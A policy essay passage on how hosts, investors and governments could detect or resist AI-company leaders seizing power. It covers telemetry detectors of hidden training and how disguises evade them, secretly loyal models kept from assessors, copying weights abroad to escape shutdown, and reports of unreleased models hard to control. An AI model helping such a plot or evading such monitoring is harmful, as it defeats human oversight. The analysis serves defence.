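The leverage a Gulf state gets from hosting an AI company's compute depends on how much of that compute is there. A company with 2 gigawatts, about what Anthropic had at the start of 2026, would lose a tenth of its compute if it ran 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi and the UAE switched them off. If the company grew to 10 gigawatts and used the full 1-gigawatt cluster there, it would still stand to lose a tenth.

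MGX and its partners also bought Aligned Data Centers, a data center landlord in the United States. MGX would have to persuade its partners before trying to cut a tenant's power, and US courts and police would settle any dispute over who could do so.

The US government has some control over the Gulf sites because American companies need export licenses to send advanced chips there. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 and Humain if they met strict security and reporting requirements. These conditions are meant mainly to keep the chips and their computing power away from China. The first Nvidia chips for the Abu Dhabi campus arrived in May 2026. If the UAE sided with an American executive who was trying to seize power, the US government could refuse further licenses and order American firms to stop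 helping, but the chips already installed could keep running.

A foreign data center could keep an AI company running after everyone else withdrew their support. If every American host cut the company off once its leaders had openly begun to seize power, its engineers could copy the model to Abu Dhabi in minutes, unless they had already done so. A 200-megawatt site there could power roughly 100,000 chips, at about 2 kilowatts per chip including cooling, which is enough to run a great many AI agents. The US government could not send police to switch off the chips, so it would have to persuade the UAE to do it, or use sanctions or force against a longtime partner.

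### When a state would help, wait or withdraw

The Gulf monarchies have no democratic principles to defend, and some have supported a coup before. After Egypt's army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, in July 2013, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Kuwait pledged $12 billion to the new government within about a week. Qatar had given billions to Morsi's government, so each state backed the side that suited its interests. Egypt is weaker evidence for how they would treat a coup in Washington, because they rely on the United States for protection, weapons and AI chips, and did not rely on Egypt for any of these.

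That dependence is the best reason to expect them to be careful. If a Gulf state helped with a failed seizure of power, the US government could freeze its American investments, cut off its chip supply and withdraw military protection. If the seizure succeeded, however, the state could gain a lot, because a leader who controlled the most capable AI could offer better access to it and firmer security guarantees than an elected government would.

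An invented example shows how these stakes might affect the decision. The numbers compare each choice with staying neutral.

| Choice | If the seizure succeeds | If it fails | Better than neutrality when the chance of success is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help the leader | +1 | −4 | Above 80% |
| Withdraw money or compute | −2 | +0.5 | Below 20% |

With these values, the state would withdraw only if an attempt was already likely to fail, help only if it was already likely to succeed, and otherwise wait. This would barely deter a leader, because the threat of withdrawal matters most when the outcome is in doubt.

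A state that hosts data centers might commit itself earlier if it could change the outcome. Suppose an attempt had a 70% chance of success, and using a Gulf data center would raise it to 85%. Helping would then be worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.25 to the state, so it would do better by helping even though 70% is below the threshold in the table. A fund with 2% of the shares and no data centers could not improve the odds this way.

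Three things would make a state quicker to withdraw. MGX owns shares in rival AI companies, so a seizure of power by OpenAI's leaders could destroy its stake in Anthropic, on which it has gained $20 billion. A company leader might also favor one Gulf state over another, which would give the less favored state a reason to help Washington. Finally, a monarchy can decide quickly. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees MGX and advises on national security, so the UAE would not need to wait for a shareholder meeting.

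But if the US president supports the company's leaders, a Gulf state that wants to stay on good terms with Washington would help them. Withdrawing its compute would mean defying the country that protects it.

Some sovereign investors would reason differently. Norway's fund, which publicly opposed Musk's pay award at Tesla, answers to an elected parliament that would probably object to financing a coup. But it limits itself to 10% of a company's voting shares and doesn't host AI companies' machines.

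### A public stake at home

The United States could also become a sovereign investor. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a US fund that would hold half of the large AI companies. Altman floated giving the government 5% of OpenAI, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

Whether owning half the shares would let the fund check a leader depends on how many votes they carry. Half of Anthropic's Class A shares would carry only about 25% of the general vote, which elects a minority of the board. A law could instead let the fund appoint most of each company's board, a power no foreign fund has. The fund could then dismiss a chief executive within hours, and the directors it appointed could demand to know what the company was doing with its unreleased models.

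The same power would be dangerous if a president wanted to stay in office illegally. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Trump administration had to use threats and a blacklist, which the company could challenge in court. If the president had controlled a majority of Anthropic's board through a public fund, the directors could have replaced Amodei and dropped the limits on military use. Anthropic's rivals could not have refused either, because the fund would have owned half of every large AI company.

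Congress could make such a fund harder to misuse by giving it a share of profits but no votes, though the fund would then be no better than QIA at stopping a leader. Congress could instead give the votes to trustees with long, staggered terms, whom the president could not dismiss, and require trustees chosen by each party to agree before the fund replaced a chief executive. One faction could not easily capture that fund, but a leader with a few allies among the trustees could block a dismissal.

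## What investors and hosts can see inside an AI company

Shareholders mostly see an AI company's finances, and cloud hosts mostly see how heavily it uses their hardware. Neither normally sees what the company's leaders tell its models to do, so leaders could hide a plot to seize power from both. Employees, journalists and outside assessors are more likely to discover a plot, but shareholders and hosts might not hear from them in time to stop it.

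### What shareholders receive

A company listed in the United States publishes audited accounts every year and unaudited ones every quarter. It generally has four business days to report certain major events, such as the departure of its chief executive. Auditors would confirm that Anthropic had paid for its compute, but they would not ask what instructions its models had received. If Anthropic's leaders secretly used $50 million of compute to train a model to be loyal to them, it would look like any other research expense in the accounts. It would be about 0.5% of the $9.9 billion the company spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

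Listed companies must also warn shareholders about serious risks, but their own lawyers write the warnings and regulators do not vouch for them. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the usual notice that no regulator had "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. Leaders who hid a plot would be committing securities fraud, but that would hardly deter people already planning a coup. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must also tell shareholders at least every two years how it has served its public purpose, in a statement it writes itself.

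Investors could learn more from board papers. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect minutes and directors' documents if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. The company has five business days to answer. If it refuses, the shareholder has to sue, and the lawsuit can take months. Since a 2025 amendment, this right has mostly covered formal records and rarely extends to emails or logs of what staff asked a model to do. A chief executive who planned to seize power would also have no reason to tell the board.

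Investors in private companies often negotiate the right to see budgets and regular accounts, and sometimes the right to send an observer to board meetings. Once a company goes public, US rules generally stop it from giving important information to favored shareholders unless they agree to keep it confidential. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic, but they probably learn more about its daily work from hosting its computing than from being investors.

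### What a cloud host sees

Hosts collect data on their customers to bill them, plan capacity and fix faults. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues concluded that every host has at least billing records and basic technical data on how customers use its hardware.

| What the host can measure | What it may reveal | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bills | How many chips the company rents, and for how long | What the chips are doing |
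| Power draw | Whether the chips are busy, and perhaps whether they are training a model | Which model, and for what purpose |
| Chip use, memory use and temperature | The type of work | The data and the instructions |
| Network traffic | How much data enters and leaves, and usually where it goes | The contents, if the company encrypts them |

A host could learn the most by comparing these measurements. If an AI company's leaders cut off customers and gave the freed chips to their own agents, the power draw would hardly change, but most of the traffic to customers would stop, and the host would notice within minutes. It might not be alarmed, because AI companies also move chips from customers to research for ordinary reasons. The leaders would also probably not cut off customers until they were ready to act openly.

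A landlord whose building houses leased chips sees less than a cloud host does, because the tenant monitors each chip with its own software.

Hosts normally don't see a customer's training data, its model's weights or the instructions people give the model. Heim and colleagues found that a host could not check what data a customer trained on, or whether it had run a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Instructions are especially hard to detect from outside, because an agent uses about the same chips and electricity whether it looks for security holes in a bank's software at the bank's request or in a defense ministry's software for a plotter.

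### Privacy promises and encrypted chips

Cloud hosts usually promise not to look at customers' content except as needed to run the service or obey the law. This promise is especially important to AI companies because hosts such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop competing models. A host that secretly read a customer's files would break its contract and frighten its other customers, including banks and governments.

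Encryption can enforce the promise. Customers routinely encrypt stored files and data crossing a network, but an ordinary chip has to decrypt the data to work on it. Someone with enough control over the host's systems might then be able to read it. Confidential computing decrypts the data only inside a protected part of the hardware that the host's software cannot read. The chip can also sign a statement identifying the program it has loaded, which the customer can check before sending any secrets.

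An AI company that used confidential computing to protect its models from thieves would also hide them from a suspicious host. The signed statements could still give hosts some information. Heim and colleagues suggested that, with more research, customers could use confidential computing to prove detailed facts about their work without revealing the data. For example, a company might prove that it had tested a model for hidden loyalties. But its leaders would have to agree to provide the proof, and they could run a different model on machines the proof did not cover.

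### Hosts as record keepers and verifiers

Heim and colleagues argued that hosts could help governments enforce rules on AI, much as banks help enforce rules against money laundering. Under their proposal, hosts would protect models from theft, keep records of who used large amounts of compute, verify what those customers said about their work, and cut off customers who broke the rules. For example, a developer might have to notify the government before a very large training run, and its host would check that notice against the compute the developer actually used.

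The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would have required American hosts to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a host would have had to report even if it was only aware of a high probability of such training, so it could not deliberately ignore the signs. The trade group i2Coalition, in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), asked the department to let hosts rely on what customers certified about their own models.

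The proposal exempted accounts held by Americans, so it would not have helped expose a plot at Anthropic or OpenAI. It also appears to have stalled. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* (2024) lists it as under review since the comment period closed in April 2024. The reporting duty rested on Executive Order 14110, which had also required developers to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

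California came closer to covering American companies. *California Senate Bill 1047* would have made operators of large computing clusters assess whether a customer intended to train a powerful model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A narrower law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. It regulates developers but leaves out the duty on hosts. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators also removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, but kept protection for developers' employees who report certain risks.

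Customer checks have since returned, this time to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the advanced chips they cannot buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on November 19, requires overseas data centers to investigate who owns their customers. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data center needs a license to provide companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Before the rule, officials had held since 2009 that US export controls did not cover remote use of chips (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026)).

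None of these measures requires an American host to check what an American AI company is doing with its chips. A host that wanted to know would have to negotiate for the information or infer it from its own measurements.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Training a model draws power in a different pattern from everyday use, called inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Inference depends on when users send requests, so its power use is more irregular. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) compares training, viewed over hours, to a steady industrial load that can last for months.

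Numerical precision is an unreliable sign of whether a company is using its chips for training or inference. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that companies have trained large models with low-precision numbers, although many people assume that training needs more precise numbers than inference does.

Researchers have recently tested how well outsiders could tell what AI chips are being used for. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine routine readings from Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use, all of which a host could collect without seeing any code or data. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around one chip's power cables to get a signal that the software could not fake.

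*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looked for the repeating pattern of AI training in simulated power-meter readings for a whole data center. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used readings from a single chip and trained a detector only on permitted work, so that it would flag anything else.

| Study | Where the signal came from | Main result | When someone tried to hide the training |
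| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43% to 87% on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cables of one chip | 97% accuracy | 48% to 88% for the best disguise, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data center meter | Caught at least 96% of training, with 1% false alarms | Caught at least 87% of runs over a day |
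| Kimpson | Power cables of one chip | Flagged at least 99.9% of training | Caught all 188 episodes mixed with permitted work |

The disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested also slowed training by 28% to 69%. In small experiments by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective way to evade the data center meter required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

Hosts would have trouble relying on these methods, despite the impressive figures. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the work that was not training, so it would flag about 306 of 10,000 chips that were all serving customers. A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms but miss more training. Kimpson's detector can also fail without warning if an operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording examples of permitted work. About 90 seconds of training mixed into 28 minutes of recordings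 was enough to make the detector miss one type of hidden training completely. Nobody has shown that any of these methods works on a real data center with tens of thousands of chips.

Even a perfect classifier would reveal little about a plot, because frontier AI companies train models openly every day. Training a hidden loyalty into a model would look like any other training run, and agents working for the plotters would run inference just as customers' agents do. The classifier would be more useful if the company had promised to stop training, perhaps under a court order, because the host could check whether it had stopped.

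### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft has already had to find out, without looking at a powerful customer's data, whether that customer was misusing its machines. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian, which had investigated with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud (Capacity's *Microsoft cuts cloud and AI services to Israeli military unit* (2025)). Sources in the unit said the system could process up to "a million calls an hour", and internal documents projected that it would bring Microsoft hundreds of millions of dollars over five years, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Microsoft Disables Cloud Services for Israeli Intel Unit Citing Surveillance Misuse*.

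The Guardian reported that the system had been running since 2022. Microsoft's terms banned mass surveillance of civilians, but it had also promised not to open customers' files, and the recordings were in a closed-off part of Azure (eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry’s Azure Access After Surveillance Report*). In May 2025, Microsoft had said that an earlier review found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

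After the August report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. The lawyers examined Microsoft's own records, including financial statements, emails and messages, but not the Israeli defense ministry's content. In these records, they found that the ministry had used AI services and storage in the Netherlands, which supported parts of the report. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that its sources "had information we could not access".

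| Date in 2025 | What happened | Days since the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 6 | The Guardian published its report | 0 |
| August 15 | Microsoft announced the review | 9 |
| September 25 | Microsoft announced that it had disabled the services | 50 |

Microsoft disabled only certain subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services, and kept working with the ministry on cybersecurity and other projects. AP's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* reports that the company would not explain how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to any of the military's hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* notes press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a rival cloud.

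The case shows that a host may be able to confirm alleged misuse from its own business records even if it could not have discovered the misuse alone. Microsoft presumably already had the storage and billing figures, but they meant little until journalists described what the storage was for. An AI company's host would have a harder task because it expects such a customer to use chips and storage heavily.

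A plot that needed only six weeks would have succeeded before Microsoft disabled anything. A host would probably act faster against a coup in its own country. Amazon removed Parler within days, but the evidence was public. If evidence of a coup were inside a private account, a host might spend weeks investigating unless someone leaked it.

Microsoft has since let its employees anonymously report suspected misuse of its technology to managers. But the people most likely to know about a plot at an AI company work for that company, not for its host.

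### Models that customers never see

Partners can also learn about an AI company by using its models. Amazon's researchers reportedly found Fable's weaknesses by questioning it, but they could not have done this with a model that Anthropic kept to itself.

In November 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than the ones they sold, and that the unreleased models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies did so, customers would know even less about what their leaders could do. Customers might assume that a leader still needed thousands of staff and a steady income when an unreleased model could already do much of the staff's work.

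A host might not notice the difference either. It could see that a large training run had ended and that many chips were now doing inference, but it couldn't tell from power use and traffic how capable the new model was.

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. But the developers write the summaries themselves, the law mainly covers mass casualties and very costly damage, and officials do not have to share the information with customers or hosts.

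### Assessors inside the companies

Independent assessors can now see much more than any commercial partner can. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic compared the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which each work within an agreed scope.

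These assessors can publish what they find, so partners could learn about it. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. A public warning would reach every host, customer and shareholder on the same day, and they would be more likely to believe it than an accusation from a competitor.

Before the assessors could warn anyone about a plot, they would have to find it. They mainly study how models behave and how well the companies' safeguards work, and executives who wanted a secretly loyal model would try to keep it away from them. Six people also cannot review everything that a company's staff and AI agents do. If they found something suspicious, they would need time to rule out innocent explanations, and a redaction could remove the detail that made their warning convincing. METR also has no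 power to give orders, whereas bank examiners can take their concerns to a regulator that does.

Leaders who feared discovery could end the assessors' access, but that would itself be a warning, especially if the assessors announced it. A cloud host could ask for a contract clause requiring the AI company to notify the host within a day if an assessor lost access or complained of obstruction. That notice would give the host a reason to ask questions without reading any of the company's data.

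## Why partners may fail to act together

Even if every compute supplier, customer and shareholder received a warning on the same day, each might wait for another to act first, because a partner that withdraws would bear the losses alone, while all the partners would benefit if the seizure of power failed.

### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985), the sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled a group in which any one member can provide something everyone wants, but must give something up to do so.

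Suppose any one of n partners could stop a seizure of power by withdrawing. If at least one withdraws, every partner gains b. Each partner that withdraws also loses c, which is less than b. They all decide at the same time, without talking to each other.

A partner that acts ends up with b − c. A partner that waits gets b if at least one of the others acts, and otherwise nothing. If each partner waits with probability q, waiting is worth b × (1 − q^(n−1)) on average. Partners are willing to leave the choice to chance only if acting and waiting are worth the same, which means that q^(n−1) = c/b. The probability that all n of them wait is therefore:

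(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

| Partners | Chance that each one acts, if c/b = 0.5 | Chance that nobody acts, if c/b = 0.5 | Chance that nobody acts, if c/b = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 1% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% | 6% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 8% |

Adding partners makes inaction more likely, because each one relies more on the others to act. But how much each partner would lose by acting matters even more, so inaction is much less likely with ten partners that would lose little than with two that would lose a lot.

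The partners would do better if they chose one partner to act. Diekmann (1993) pointed out that this outcome is stable, but that a group usually can't reach it without some way to coordinate. Bergstrom (2012), in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, found that larger groups are more likely to do nothing even if only one of the members who offer to act has to bear the loss from acting.

Real partners can also watch each other and change their minds. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, showed that each must then decide how long to wait for someone else to act. For example, if acting would harm a host as much as 25 days of delay, it will wait another day only if there is at least a 4% chance that someone else acts that day. With two hosts, each acts with a 4% chance per day, and the average wait is 12.5 days. With five hosts, each has four others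 to rely on, so a 1% chance per day from each is enough, and the average wait is 20 days.

### When one partner is not enough

A company with several hosts might survive the loss of any one of them. In that case, a host that withdrew on its own would lose the company's business without stopping its leaders from seizing power.

In an example with five equal hosts, three must leave to stop the attempt. One host's decision changes the outcome only if exactly two of the other four leave. If each of them leaves with probability p, the chance of this is 6p²(1 − p)², which is at most 37.5%. If c/b is 0.5, a host would leave only if it had at least a 50% chance of changing the outcome, so all five stay if they cannot coordinate. Yet if three of them could trust each other to leave, each would gain.

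If c/b is only 0.2, leaving is worthwhile for a host that thinks each of the others has a 24% to 76% chance of leaving. Below that range it expects to fail, and above it the others will probably succeed without it. The hosts could therefore settle into a pattern where nobody leaves because nobody expects anyone else to, or one where each has a 76% chance of leaving and together they stop the attempt 91% of the time.

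Small differences between hosts can also determine how many leave. Suppose there are five hosts. The first would leave on its own, the second would leave after one departure, the third after two, and so on, so all five leave. If the first host becomes slightly more cautious and waits for one other to go, none leaves, even though the other four haven't changed.

A leader could exploit this by making private deals like those Hadshar described to Qureshi. If three of five hosts must leave to stop the attempt, the leader only has to satisfy three of the five.

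### Backing the expected winner

Soldiers face a similar problem during a military coup. For *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh concluded that a coup is a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana backed the side they expected to win, and said their political beliefs had little to do with the choice.

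Plotters therefore try to make success look certain. On the AXRP podcast, Tom Davidson described one tactic from the book. The plotter gathers the senior generals and announces that they have all agreed to the coup, and nobody objects. An AI company's leader could similarly announce that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had promised to keep the company's machines running. If Amazon said nothing for a day while its lawyers read the contract, Google might take the silence for agreement.

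The same process can work against a leader. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports Singh's argument that the plotters in the Soviet Union in 1991 had much more force than Boris Yeltsin's side. But Yeltsin's supporters convinced people that officers and soldiers were deserting the plotters, who then called off their attack on the parliament. If one host left early and publicly, the others might similarly conclude that the leader would lose.

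Orbach doubts parts of Singh's theory. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a major television station but still failed, because the president reached the public through a phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Cloud hosts would be at least as hard to silence. They also face no armed threat, so they have less reason than soldiers to choose a side quickly and could be slower to act.

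### What it costs to go first

Amazon recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, as Nolan reported, and AllMind found a further markup of $50.5 billion in Amazon's accounts for the second. Together these exceed five years of Anthropic's average payments for Amazon's cloud. Amazon's Anthropic shares would probably fall once an overt seizure began, whatever Amazon did, so withdrawing would cost it only the additional value lost by leaving. But Amazon would have to estimate that loss in the middle of a crisis.

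SpaceX depends more on Anthropic's payments. Its largest customer, reportedly Anthropic, supplied about a third of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and its other customers together paid about $9.5 billion. At full delivery, Anthropic would owe SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, so it could soon account for about half of SpaceX's revenue. SpaceX might find new tenants quickly while compute is scarce, as its lawyers have told regulators.

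Smaller hosts may be less free to leave. In its amended prospectus, quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, Anthropic warns that some of its suppliers "depend on third-party financing or credit support" to buy chips and build capacity. A host that has borrowed against its contract with Anthropic needs the rent to repay its lenders, and leaving first could bankrupt it. Broadcom could also lose money, because it has guaranteed debt on the chips Anthropic leases.

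Partners also use the company's models in their work. Microsoft's GitHub offers Claude to programmers, and Amazon resells it to more than 100,000 customers. If a partner withdrew, a leader could cut off its access within minutes, just when its engineers most needed AI help to move customers to another model.

Finally, a competitor may take the business that a partner gives up. *The Russian Business Retreat* (Sonnenfeld, Mylovanov and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happened to United Airlines after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. United stopped flying over Russia and had to cancel its New York–Mumbai route, because Air India could still use the shorter path. Similarly, if a cloud host dropped Anthropic, another host might rent Anthropic the replacement machines, perhaps on generous terms. The current chip shortage limits this risk, since few hosts have much spare capacity.

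### What companies did in Russia

The withdrawal of foreign companies from Russia is the best recent test of whether many businesses will give up revenue over a political outrage. Researchers disagree sharply about how many withdrew.

Sonnenfeld's team at Yale used companies' public statements to grade their response to Russia, from A for a clean break to F for business as usual. By February 2023, more than 1,000 companies had announced that they were leaving Russia or suspending operations there. But *Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia* (Evenett and Pisani, 2023) found that only 8.5% of companies from the European Union and the G7 had disposed of at least one Russian subsidiary by the end of November 2022. Their later journal article, *Geopolitics, conflict, and decoupling* (2023), gives a range of 5% to 13%.

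| Count | What it measures | Companies covered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yale, February 2023 | Announced exits and suspensions | Multinationals, generally with at least $100 million in revenue | More than 1,000 |
| Evenett and Pisani, November 2022 | Completed disposal of at least one subsidiary | 1,404 EU and G7 owners | 8.5% |
| Kept, an audit firm, end of 2024 | Completed exits | More than 300 foreign companies with large Russian operations | 62% |
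| Kyiv School of Economics, July 2026 | Completed exits | 4,300 foreign companies | 13.1% |

Much of the gap comes from what each team counted. Yale counted a company that closed its shops but still owned them as a success, while Evenett and Pisani did not, reasoning in IPS Journal's *A reality check on divestment from Russia* that companies might break their promises. Selling also took time, and the Russian government obstructed it. An October 2022 decree barred 45 foreign banks from disposing of their Russian assets without Vladimir Putin's personal approval. BP announced within days of the invasion that it would give up its stake in the oil company Rosneft, and wrote off $24.4 billion, but a year later Rosneft was still declaring dividends for BP.

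The teams also studied different companies. Sonnenfeld and colleagues complained that the Swiss list of 1,404 owners included hundreds of individuals, some of them Russian oligarchs, and Russian businesses such as the search company Yandex. This is a serious flaw, but it can't explain the whole gap, because even if half the entries were wrong and none of those had left, the true rate would be about 17%. Kept's count, reported in Odessa Journal's *More than 60% of Western companies have left Russia*, suggests that large companies were much more likely to leave than small ones, though many took years.

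In Kyiv School of Economics' *565 international companies have fully exited Russia* (2026), 31.9% of companies had not fully exited but had announced an exit or suspended operations, and 55% remained. Suspensions matter more for AI companies than they did for Evenett and Pisani's question, because a cloud host only has to switch off its machines and doesn't need to find a buyer for anything.

Companies did influence each other. Sonnenfeld told CNBC, in an interview carried by NBC Washington, that chief executives said they were "looking for the affirmation of others", and that the announcements then had a "snowball effect". Sonnenfeld has an interest in believing that the list worked, but later research partly supports that view. Kanchanasakdichai, Liaukonytė and Žaldokas (2026), in *Geopolitical Pressure, Consumer Demand, and Corporate Responses*, studied 220 companies with American shops,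 restaurants and other outlets. Those that attracted more attention online when Yale published its list began withdrawing sooner.

Many companies seem to have hoped that an announcement would be enough. Only 43 of the 220 left completely, and companies tended to withdraw more slowly when investors had reacted well to their first announcement. An AI company's host could likewise announce a "review" of the relationship, receive praise for it and keep supplying compute.

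Leaving Russia was also cheaper for most multinationals than leaving Anthropic would be for SpaceX, because Russia supplied a tiny part of their revenue. Evenett and Pisani found that the companies that left tended to be less profitable than those that stayed. Partners would have a stronger motive to resist a seizure of power in their own country, but they would also fear that the person they abandoned might soon govern them.

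### When a joint withdrawal breaks competition law

Partners could solve much of this problem by agreeing to leave together, but such an agreement might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can generally decide on its own to stop doing business with another, but an agreement among competitors to do so is a group boycott. Courts may rule a boycott illegal automatically if the companies control something a rival needs and use it to shut that rival out. In other cases, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits.

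These rules make it risky for cloud hosts to act together. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX compete to rent out machines, and they also develop models that compete with Claude. A joint decision to cut off Anthropic could look like an attempt to weaken a rival. A good cause is not always a defense. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled against dress designers who had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. It held that the boycott was illegal even if the copying was also illegal.

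Antitrust law, like liability for breach of contract, is a greater obstacle to hosts in the weeks before an overt coup than during one, because they would most need to compare suspicions beforehand. A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused.

A lawsuit filed on September 18, 2026 shows how little it can take to attract an antitrust claim. On September 12, Amodei had published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down together, and the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Four subscribers then sued Anthropic and the other three companies, arguing that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They built the complaint from the companies' own public statements, according to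 Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

The subscribers may lose their lawsuit, which concerns a slowdown rather than a boycott. But their complaint makes a distinction that hosts would also have to respect. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers object only to an agreement between companies, not to a company slowing down by itself. A host could therefore announce its own withdrawal and let others follow, which would be less risky than phoning them first, because similar decisions are not enough to prove an agreement.

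Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety discussions, but the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the companies' sincerity (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Most experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than this debate suggests.

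### Orders that bind everyone

A government order could remove most of these reasons to wait. If every host must stop serving the company, none loses the business to a competitor. A host that obeys also has a good defense against claims that it broke its contract or joined a boycott.

An order with a penalty can also remove the need for hosts to trust each other. In the example with five hosts, leaving cost 0.5b, and no host would leave unless it trusted two others to leave too. If a host that disobeyed the order would lose 0.6b in fines, leaving would be the better choice whatever the others did.

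An order from an authority that everyone recognizes can settle what people expect each other to do, even without a penalty. Orbach describes how a revolt by young Japanese officers in February 1936 at first divided the army's leaders. Once it was clear that the emperor wanted the revolt suppressed, nobody with influence could support it any longer.

American officials might not have a suitable order ready. The main US sanctions law covers threats that come at least partly from abroad, so officials would probably need a court order or another emergency power to act against an American company's leaders. Hosts would also hesitate if a court and the president gave them opposite instructions.

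### Clauses agreed in advance

Hosts could instead specify in their contracts when they would suspend service, before anyone has a reason to wait. For example, service might stop automatically if a court found that the company's leaders were trying to take power illegally, or if a named independent body declared an emergency. No contract between an AI company and its hosts is publicly known to include such a clause.

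To deal with the threshold, each host's contract could say that the host will suspend service only when hosts with at least 60% of the company's compute are ready to do the same. No host would then risk leaving alone. Some might still refuse to sign and hope that others supplied the 60%. Requiring every host to sign would prevent this but would give each of them a veto.

The AI company would have to accept these clauses, and it would worry about hosts abusing them. For example, Musk has claimed that SpaceX may "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, but SpaceX sells a competing model and could benefit from doing so. An independent body could decide when a clause applied, but the company's leader might pressure its members or dispute their decision in court.

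The hosts would also have to avoid making an illegal agreement with each other. The AI company could offer each host the same clause separately, but a court might still see a collective agreement if each signed only because the others did. The Justice Department can tell companies whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement, so they would do well to ask years before a crisis.

### One host large enough to act alone

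If only one host can stop the attempt, it can't leave the job to anyone else. In Diekmann's model, it acts whenever it gains more from stopping the attempt than it loses by acting. The chance that nobody acts is then zero, compared with 42% when five partners could each stop the attempt.

SpaceX may come close to this position. By the earlier estimate, it supplies about 40% of Anthropic's compute, so its departure would leave about 60%, which is enough for a plan that needed half but not for one that needed 70%. Unless the other hosts knew this, they might rely on SpaceX to stop a plan that it couldn't stop alone.

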